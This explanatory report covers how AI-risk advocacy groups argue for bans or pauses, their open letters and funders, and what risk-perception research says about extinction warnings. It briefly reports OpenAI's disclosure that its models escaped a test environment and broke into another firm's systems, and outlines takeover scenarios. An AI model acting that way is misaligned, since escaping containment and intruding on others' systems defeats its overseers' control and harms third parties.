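# How advocacy groups present existential risk from AI to policymakers

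## Who campaigns on existential risk from AI, and what they claim

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For decades the idea mainly interested philosophers and a few computer scientists. Since 2023, non-profit organisations, protest groups and employees of AI companies have also campaigned for legislators and voters to act on the risk, though they disagree about what action to take.

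Extinction risk is the risk that every human being dies. Existential risk is broader, because it also includes outcomes in which people survive but have no say over their future. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human input. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. Campaigners discussing the same technology may open with lost jobs or with rogue machines, and that choice steers listeners towards different remedies.

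Campaigners mostly use "superintelligence" to mean AI that greatly outperforms humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, uses a similar definition. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it less strictly, as AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, also count any system that could destroy or disempower humanity, whatever its general ability. President Trump uses the word differently. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would write "super intelligence" wherever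 it used to write "artificial intelligence". American officials who use the term may therefore mean AI in general, including ordinary chatbots.

### The shared argument, and where opponents leave it

Campaigners word the case differently, but most of them argue in roughly these steps:

1. Leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and could succeed within about ten years.
2. Once AI systems do AI research themselves, capability may grow faster than people can understand or check it.
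3. Nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than its makers.
4. Such a system, if its goals differ from people's, could push humanity aside for good or kill everyone.
5. No company or country can afford to stop alone, so governments have to act together.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which does not require a malicious machine. Morgan (2026), in UnHerd, retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard illustration, in which a powerful system told to make as many paperclips as possible gets rid of people because they are in the way. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, describes a more military scenario in the September 2026 article *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, in which swarms of autonomous systems overpower governments and their security services.

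People who think the risk is overstated reject the early steps, the fourth, or both. Most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, April 2026). In their view, the forecasts overrate existing systems and underrate how complicated the real world is. The article cites no survey to support "most", and an expert who rejects claims of imminent danger may still worry about the danger in twenty years.

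Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, told a US Senate forum that physicists had once faced persistent fears that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, which it did not. But she conceded that policymakers cannot tell which AI experts are right, and that research on AI safety is still young. The collider example is therefore a good reason to be wary of apocalyptic language, but it is rather weak evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would agree on a definition of human-level AI, test for it and prepare a response in case anyone builds it.

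People who put present harms first can accept all five steps and still object to how policymakers divide their attention. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going to the rival camps has polarised policymakers at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention.

The camp that puts competition with China first objects to the last step. It argues that if the United States slows down, it will lose its lead and the danger will arrive anyway from somewhere else. The Trump administration's policy leans this way. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes an executive order that rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, though it also contains measures on national security. Trump also belongs to the sceptics. Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders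 and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he phoned the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who was on stage, and called the talk of AI destroying the world a hoax. Miotti replies that superintelligence built anywhere threatens every country, so an American ban must come with agreements to prevent and deter it abroad. RedState, a conservative site, raises the fair question of who would enforce that in *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), an attack on the Sanders bill. Much of the dispute with this camp is about whether China would sign such agreements and whether anyone could check that it complied.

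### What each group wants

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI) everywhere. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour treat an international prohibition as the only way to avert extinction. The group drafts bills, briefs legislators and produces videos. According to its *About Us* page, ControlAI is a non-profit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax status that lets an organisation lobby as its main activity. It does not oppose AI in general, and their article defends AI for science, defence and economic competition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a much older research non-profit in Berkeley, California, also seeks an international halt. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book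 that did most to bring the extinction argument to general readers.

PauseAI began as a group of volunteers and became a registered foundation in February 2024. It wants a halt to the training of the most powerful systems until developers can make them safe. News reports often mention Stop AI alongside PauseAI, but the two groups differ in their methods and goals. Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI and left to practise civil disobedience, which PauseAI does not allow. Stop AI's members have blocked the entrances of OpenAI's offices. According to Morgan, the group wants a permanent international ban on both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, a wider ban than ControlAI's. Artificial general intelligence means AI about as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks.

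Many employees of the AI companies want a milder measure, the ability to slow the whole field down by agreement. Miotti thinks this misses the point because slower development would still lead to superintelligence. The employees respond that the extra time would be useful for security measures and oversight. Who is right depends on whether researchers would find a way to control such systems if they had a few more years, and nobody has shown whether they would.

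The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, mainly does preparatory work. It does research, advocacy and "field-building", which means drawing more people into the subject. Speaking for the center in 2023, its director, Dan Hendrycks, asked for guardrails and for institutions to be set up before the danger arises, measures that fall well short of a ban.

The Future of Life Institute is harder to classify, and its letters are the best guide to its position. It has asked for a six-month pause, licensing and a conditional prohibition, each time with different partners.

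### Four open letters

The Future of Life Institute published the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other research and products already on the market could continue. The letter's concerns ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation, so people with quite different worries could sign it. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signers, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000, but the companies ignored the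 letter.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach, with a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war but made no request. According to its preamble, the *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to make severe risks easier to discuss and to let experts see how many others shared the concern. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. Signing committed them to very little, since a chief executive could sign and start training a larger model the next day.

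The Future of Life Institute issued another request on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signers were a broader group than before. Hardin again named Hinton and Bengio, but also former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. He named no serving head of a leading AI company, whereas three had signed the one-sentence statement.

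The Future of Life Institute at one point counted 71,390 signatures on the statement's own site, including 5,000 from a petition by another group, Ekō, and later gave a total of 134,015 in its list of open letters. Headlines described the proposal as a ban, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was a requirement for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The statement does not specify who would certify a scientific consensus or how anyone would measure public support, so it can be read either way. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the results of the poll that accompanied the launch. He announced that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but the release reported only that 5% favoured the present state of unregulated development and that 64% thought superintelligence should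 wait for scientific agreement that it is safe.

Employees of AI companies published the fourth letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another firm's systems. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not yet ask for those tools to be used. Their number rose from 1,171 in an early version of the letter's page to the 1,324 that Willison later recorded. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

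The signers' views differ. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes personal comments from beneath the text. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the tools will not become excessive. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive. The joint text does not mention extinction, which was the whole subject of the 2023 sentence, although at least five people, including Amodei, signed both.

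OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A legislator should therefore read the letter as a guide to what the companies could accept, as well as to what their staff fear.

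### Who pays

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over roughly a decade on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The most influential are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives through Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype. Both were also early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn supports ControlAI, according to a Wired report quoted by RedState, and Germany's Bundestag lobby register lists donations as the group's main source of funds for 2025. Miotti and his colleagues say they need about $50 million a year. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on online creators who make videos and posts about AI safety. PauseAI spends its donations on smaller things, such as volunteer stipends, travel and protests.

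The best-funded opponent is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections). It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to CNBC reporting cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The Intercept put the Brockmans' contributions at $25 million, a figure repeated in HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

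In the 2026 elections, groups that favour stronger AI safeguards spent more overall than the industry-funded Leading the Future. By CNBC's count up to 20 October, they spent $32.1 million in primaries and $6.9 million on general election races, while Leading the Future spent about $26 million and $8 million. In one Democratic primary in New York, a committee with Anthropic's backing spent about $15 million for Alex Bores, who wrote a state AI safety law, against $8.3 million from the other side, but Bores lost. These committees campaign for AI rules in general and for the right of states to make them, so their spending was not specifically for warnings about extinction. Anthropic's role is also less direct than "backing" suggests. Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First network, and the company gave millions to a linked non-profit on condition that none of it went to election work, according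 to an investigation by The Intercept that Arab48 (2026) summarised in Arabic.

The overlap between donors and investors has produced two opposite accusations. The industry's super PACs allege that the "doomers" promote regulation that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now warns about AI, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the companies, but he worries that many of them are too close to the companies to propose anything that would seriously hurt them. The first accusation is somewhat plausible for committees that Anthropic helps to finance, but it fits ControlAI badly, because the prohibition on superintelligence it seeks would also bind the company in which Tallinn invested.

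## What risk-perception research says about warnings of catastrophe

Psychologists have run experiments on frightening messages since the early 1950s. Campaigners often repeat their theories without knowing it, such as "make it personal" and "never scare people without giving them something to do."

Most of this research concerns health or natural hazards and ordinary citizens, very often students. Legislators decide on behalf of other people, have staff who can check a claim, and have to think about their party, and these differences could matter a lot. If a frightening leaflet persuades students to get a tetanus injection, that is weak evidence that a similar leaflet would persuade a senator to sponsor a bill. The theories are useful for deciding what to test on legislators, but they are rather poor instructions for advocates.

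### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and other psychologists began asking people to rate many hazards on the same scales, to find out why some hazards frighten them more than others. This method is called the psychometric paradigm. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes an early study in which respondents rated 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, how new it is, how well scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once.

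Many of these hazard ratings are correlated, so researchers reduce them to a few underlying factors. The best known are dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread if it could be catastrophic and fatal and people feel unable to control it. It scores high on the unknown factor if it is unfamiliar and poorly understood, often because its effects are delayed or invisible. *An Integrated Approach to Nuclear Risk Governance in Decommissioning* uses these factors to explain why people react strongly to radiation and nuclear waste. People generally judge dreaded and unfamiliar risks to be larger, and according to *Searching for New Directions for Energy Policy*, laypeople rely on such qualities more than on probabilities.

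An unstoppable machine that kills everyone would presumably score near the top on both factors. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* presents the Basel Risk Norms, a dataset of ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, vaccination and nuclear energy, on scales such as calm to dread and known to unknown. But the rating for "artificial intelligence" averages the answers of respondents who may have had different things in mind, such as chatbots, so it cannot show how people see the extinction scenario.

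*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) tests the theory on newer data. As before, ratings of catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences formed one factor, and ratings of how little the public and scientists know formed another. For half of the hazards, however, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third. Campaigners' central claim is loss of control, and this result means that saying nobody could stop a catastrophe may affect listeners separately from saying it would be terrible, and may need its own explanation.

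People can dread an event intensely without expecting it to happen. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people dread but consider fairly unlikely. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* reports a similar finding from a representative survey in Germany, where respondents' ratings of how likely an AI scenario was had little or no correlation with their ratings of how risky it was. Campaigners who get people to agree that extinction would be dreadful may therefore have done nothing to convince them that it could happen.

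People who consider a technology useful also tend to consider it safe, a pattern that *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) both describe as recurring across technologies. A legislator who hopes that AI will cure diseases will therefore probably start out less worried about it. Praising useful AI, as ControlAI does, might keep such a legislator listening, or it might make the warning less believable. The correlation doesn't show which, and the review *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found little systematic research on how people form their views of AI's risks.

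### Fear and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people by stressing the harm they will suffer if they ignore its advice. Concern that such messages can fail dates back to at least 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defensive reactions to them. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises these reactions: people stop paying attention, become hostile to the person warning them, or play down the threat and forget the message.

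Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, is an attempt to predict when people will react like that and when they will act on the warning. It works in steps:

1. The listener judges the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them personally.
2. If the threat seems minor or remote, the listener loses interest and the message has no further effect.
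3. If the threat seems serious, the listener becomes afraid and judges efficacy. Would the proposed action work, and am I able to take it?
4. If both answers are yes, the listener tries to control the danger by taking the action.
5. If either answer is no, the listener tries to control the fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or getting angry with the messenger.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 named a threat but proposed no action, so on this model it gave frightened readers nothing to do. A request for a ban gives them an action, but a legislator can easily doubt that it would work. She may be able to introduce the bill and still think it pointless if laboratories in China continue the banned work.

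The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 248 independent samples with 27,372 participants. On average, people who saw the more frightening message ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to its position than people who saw a milder message or none (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This effect is modest, putting the average person in the frightened group closer to the message's position than roughly 61% of the comparison group.

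Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for messages without one. Messages without one still worked, which contradicts the strong version of the theory, that fear without efficacy backfires. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, advice or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average. The efficacy comparison is mostly between different studies, though, so the messages with efficacy statements may also have been better in other ways.

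An average can also hide individual failures. In one experiment on bulimia from the collection, the frightening message moved people away from the advice when efficacy was low (−0.60) and strongly towards it when efficacy was high (1.40), but each figure is based on only 22 people. In a separate experiment, described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed participants pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination, but the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

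Three further results from the meta-analysis bear on extinction warnings:

- More fear did not help beyond a certain point. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. A campaigner who has already said that everyone could die probably gains little by describing how.
- Messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain. Messages that also stressed the listener's own risk changed all three.
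- Fear appeals worked about twice as well for one-off actions, such as a vaccination, as for repeated ones, such as exercise. Signing a statement or voting for a bill is a one-off action, so this is mildly encouraging for campaigners, if it carries over to politics at all.

The research on warnings may not apply to policymakers hearing about existential risk from AI. Of the 248 samples, 145 were made up of university students and 202 concerned health. Only 13 dealt with the environment or society, and the effect in those was 0.24 but could plausibly have been close to zero.

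Researchers also still disagree about fear appeals in health, where the evidence is best. The University of Waterloo's *5c. Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts the result with a 2013 meta-analysis of six studies, in which threat had an effect only when efficacy was high. Changing behaviour has proved harder than changing attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Anyone who reports that a warning raised concern about AI should expect to be asked what people then did.

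Some indirect evidence suggests that efficacy matters for AI policy too. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether respondents thought the EU's proposed AI rules were adequate. This is a correlation, and the survey covered the EU's proposal, not a ban on superintelligence, but it suggests that people judge the proposed policy as well as the danger.

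### Examples, large numbers and fast growth

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After news of a plane crash, flying seems more dangerous. Human extinction has never happened, so people have no past examples to recall.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, use risk-perception research to explain why vivid stories of present harm engage the public when years of extinction warnings produced no mass movement. They accept that the risk is real and want the public to act on it, so they criticise the campaign from within. They cite web search data showing very little interest in "AI extinction" and almost no searches for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots, including Adam Raine's. Searches indicate curiosity more than support for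 a law, but the timing fits their explanation.

Trippenbach and colleagues think that films such as *Terminator* help audiences imagine a machine takeover but also teach them to treat it as fiction. Such films may therefore make takeover seem less likely than the availability heuristic would suggest, given how easily they come to mind. Real incidents don't have this drawback. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment, campaigners gained a memorable example, though one very far short of extinction. Examples that are easy to recall can also make a rare harm look common, which is one way that alarm can distort policy.

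The paper also relies on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. A parent can imagine losing a child to a chatbot's influence much more easily than being killed by a superintelligence. This argument is plausible, but the effect concerns memory, and people who remember a message may not act on it.

Concern tends to grow much more slowly than the number of victims, which Slovic has studied as "psychic numbing". Eight billion deaths do not feel a thousand times worse than eight million. If so, moving from "millions could die" to "everyone could die" adds little emotional force, even though that step makes the risk existential and is what matters most to many campaigners. An old experiment included in the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues suggests that threatening more people may not make a message more persuasive.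 Powell (1965) tested threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation. Only the threat to the family persuaded people (0.84); the threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01), and the threat to the listener had the reverse effect (−0.52). The participants were all men, and each version had fewer than 30 of them, so chance could easily explain differences of this size.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Suppose some measure of AI capability starts at 1 and doubles every six months. A person who sees it rise by 1 in the first six months, and expects the same rise every six months, will predict 7 after three years, but the true figure is 64. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments that found this bias even in highly educated people who knew about it. They argue that the bias makes recursive self-improvement, in which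 AI speeds up its own development, sound unrealistic, along with any forecast that depends on it.

The bias can explain why people miscalculate a growth curve they accept, but not why many sceptics doubt that the curve will continue. A campaigner who treats every sceptic of fast timelines as bad at arithmetic will misread the disagreement, and will be in an awkward position if the forecast date passes without the predicted events.

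### Reminders of death

Terror management theory holds that people control the anxiety of knowing they will die by holding on to their self-esteem and to a cultural worldview that gives their lives meaning. A reminder of death, which researchers call mortality salience, should therefore make them defend that worldview more strongly. At first, they may also push the thought away by disputing whatever raised it.

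Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages fail first because they make people defensive. A slogan as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches attention, they say, but most people then become defensive and dismiss it. They suggest that people already working on AI safety are unusual in being able to hear such a message and act on it.

*Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, weakens the evidence for terror management theory because it failed to replicate one of the theory's classic experiments, from 1994. In the original, Americans who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. Twenty-one laboratories in the United States repeated the experiment with more than 2,200 participants. About half designed their own version, and the rest followed a procedure that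 original authors had helped to refine. Neither group found the effect. The combined estimate was 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 0.82 in a 2010 meta-analysis of the published experiments.

Defenders of the theory point out that the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election, when measurements of American patriotism may have been unusual. At least one of the original authors said he would not have run the study at that time. Klein and colleagues say their failure to reproduce the effect does not prove it unreal. One psychologist who has argued against the theory for three decades says his own laboratory has reproduced the effect more than a dozen times.

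Even so, further tests have mostly gone against the claim that thinking about death makes people cling to their worldview. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a reanalysis that tried many defensible ways of handling the same data, most of which gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more failed replications, with 101 participants in Norway and 784 in the United States. A *Registered Replication Report* with 3,447 participants in 11 countries supported a much narrower claim, that researchers can make people think of death, most clearly when they measure such thoughts straight away.

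Fear-appeal research allows a more direct test of terror management theory, because 89 of the 248 studies in the meta-analysis used messages that mentioned death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about these messages and found statistical support for none. The raw averages do differ slightly in the direction the theory predicts. When the advice threatened a source of self-esteem, such as a tan, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of −0.11, compared with 0.48 for those that did not. But the 0.48 figure comes from only six samples, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

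Two of Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples also conflict with their use of terror management theory. Their best example of a story that moved the public is a teenager's suicide, which is a reminder of death. They also list *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised people. They explain its success by noting that audiences knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities. This explains well why the film felt real, but if people avoid reminders of death, they should have avoided this film too. Their case against leading with extinction would be stronger if it rested on the lack of familiar examples, and it would lose little without terror management theory.

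### Two kinds of framing

Campaigners use "framing" for two things. Equivalence framing states the same facts in different words. "There is a 10% chance of catastrophe" and "there is a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe" describe the same estimate, so if listeners react differently, the wording must be the cause. Emphasis framing puts different facts first, such as lost jobs or extinction, so a different reaction may just show that people care more about one harm than the other.

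Health researchers have studied something close to equivalence framing by comparing messages about what people gain by following advice with messages about what they lose by ignoring it. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants in which messages about gains were more persuasive for preventing disease. This can be true alongside the finding that fear appeals work, because Tannenbaum and colleagues compared frightening messages with milder ones or with silence, and a frightening message may be more persuasive than silence but less persuasive than a hopeful message.

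Most of the choices that AI campaigners debate are about which concerns to emphasize, and most message tests on AI compare such choices. This limits what can be concluded when one message wins. If an opening about jobs gains more support for "regulating AI" than an opening about extinction, the new supporters may want retraining schemes and have no interest in a ban on superintelligence. The two concerns do not necessarily compete, however. In experiments at the University of Zurich, warnings of catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms.

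### What the theories predict for one message

A simple extinction message might read, "Within ten years, superintelligent AI could kill every person on Earth. Tell Congress to ban it." The theories make different predictions about this message and suggest different changes to it.

| Theory | Predicted reaction | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Psychometric paradigm | The risk seems very large, because it is fatal, new and uncontrollable | Stress how unfamiliar the danger is |
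| Extended parallel process model | People act if they believe a ban would work and that Congress will listen; otherwise they deny the threat | Explain how the ban would work |
| Availability heuristic | The risk seems unlikely, because nobody can recall an example | Start with a real incident |
| Insensitivity to the number of deaths | "Every person" moves people little more than a smaller disaster would | Talk about a few particular people |
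| Exponential growth bias | Ten years sounds far too soon | Show the growth step by step |
| Terror management theory | People dismiss the message and defend what they already believe | Leave death out |

Some of this advice is contradictory. Stressing how unfamiliar the danger is should make it feel larger, but it also makes it harder to picture and so less believable. Starting with a real incident, such as an AI system breaking out of a test, may make loss of control seem more likely but also more ordinary. The better approach depends on whether the listener finds the idea of AI escaping control absurd or already accepts it but isn't worried about the consequences.

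Speed creates a similar conflict. To overcome exponential growth bias, campaigners need to show how quickly AI capability could grow. But faster growth leaves Congress less time to act, and a treaty with China takes longer than an act of Congress. A message that makes the danger feel close may therefore convince listeners that nothing can be done about it, which is when people start to deny the threat, according to Witte's model.

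Witte's model and terror management theory conflict most directly, and an experiment could test which is right. Researchers would write four versions of the message, with and without a mention of death, and with and without a believable account of how a ban would work. If Witte is right, adding that account should make the message that mentions death effective. If terror management theory is right, mentioning death should trigger the same defences however good the remedy sounds. A campaign could run this experiment on a few thousand members of the public fairly cheaply. Testing members of Congress would be much harder, because there are only 535 and most would not agree to take part.

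## Choosing which harm to lead with

People who believe that AI could kill everyone disagree about whether campaigners should open with that risk. A campaigner could instead start with lost jobs, teenagers who confide in chatbots or a data centre planned nearby, and mention extinction later or never.

The case for opening with extinction is that a ban on superintelligence only makes sense as a response to that risk. A listener who first hears about chatbots harming teenagers will reasonably ask for age limits. Few other groups warn about extinction, whereas trade unions will speak up about jobs and parents about children whatever the AI safety movement does. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI politics, gives a tactical reason in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He thinks the movement's best assets are its credible experts and vague public support for regulation, and that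 a badly run popular campaign could ruin both.

The case for leading with a present harm starts from salience, or how high people rank an issue among those they care about. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when few voters care about an issue, elites and institutions settle it, and the technology lobby is strong. They want campaigners to start with harms that voters already worry about and direct the resulting pressure towards general rules. A scandal over suicides linked to chatbots, for example, could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which might also help against worse dangers. They admit that the pressure could just as well produce only age limits for chatbots. The strategy depends on turning public pressure into general rules, which message tests cannot examine because it happens in legislatures.

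Campaigners who lead with local harms, unlike those who lead with extinction, can try to influence a decision that somebody nearby is about to make. In ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, the British research group Social Change Lab notes that every data centre needs a planning application, a zoning decision, a water permit and elected officials willing to approve it. Residents know whom to press and can see whether it worked, which gives them a sense of efficacy that is hard to create with a warning about superintelligence.

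### A worried public with other priorities

Most people say they worry about AI when surveys ask them. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to communicate AI risk to the public, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, report that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. *UK Compass*, which draws on a survey of 2,774 British adults, reports overwhelming support for more active regulation.

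But the people in Seismic's survey also ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a request for research funding, Social Change Lab describes a "mobilization gap" in which majorities want regulation but few people join a group or a protest. A March 2026 rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. A legislator who sees a poll with large majorities for AI rules therefore has reason to ask how many of those people would change their vote over the issue.

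Public concern about loss of control is harder to establish. In one account of Seismic's findings, concern fell from 67% to 36% within two years. Trippenbach and colleagues instead describe it as steady at around 60% in various polls, citing a 2023 British government survey and Seismic's own. Their version is safer to use because Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, so a two-year fall would need an earlier figure from another survey, probably with a different question. The reported drop to 36% is therefore not proof that extinction warnings have backfired. The 60% figure also doesn't mean that most people expect a catastrophe, since the same paper by Trippenbach and colleagues cites several surveys in which the public considers one unlikely.

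### Asking people to choose between messages

In the best-known comparison of openings, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages with 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

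Their method was maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It works like this:

1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, which a computer picks at random.
2. She chooses the most compelling of the four and the least compelling.
3. She does this 15 times, with a new random set each time.
4. Analysts combine everyone's choices into a score for each message.

Fifteen sets of four make 60 places for 18 messages, so each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average. In its simplest form, the score is:

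score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

With 1,063 respondents, each message appeared roughly 3,500 times. If people chose a message as the most compelling 1,200 times and the least compelling 500 times, its score would be (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or 0.2. A score of zero means that people chose the message as most and least compelling equally often.

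MaxDiff prevents people from calling everything important, which they tend to do on ordinary rating scales, but its scores are purely relative. Every set produces one winner and one loser, so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero. Some messages would have scored above zero and others below it whether all 18 had made people eager to sign a petition or none had. The test also had no comparison group that saw no messages, and it did not measure anyone's views before and after, so it cannot show that any message changed someone's mind.

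Messages about jobs ranked as the most persuasive, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest of all. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that such abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action", but the test could not establish this. It supports the narrower conclusion that, if people can predict what would move them to act, a campaigner with room for one line on a leaflet for the American public would do better with one of the tested messages about jobs than with one about existential risk.

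Each theme had only three messages, so one message could change a theme's average a lot. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. A clumsier or better message could likewise have changed the average for existential risk. The researchers found that the theme mattered more than the style of the message, but they acknowledge that they tried only a few of the many possible wordings.

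Their abstract also overstates the result by saying that existential risk came last in every demographic. In the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Transformer cites Seismic for the claim that existential risk comes last among the public's concerns about AI, but the test ranked messages, and someone who is very worried about extinction can still find a message about jobs more compelling.

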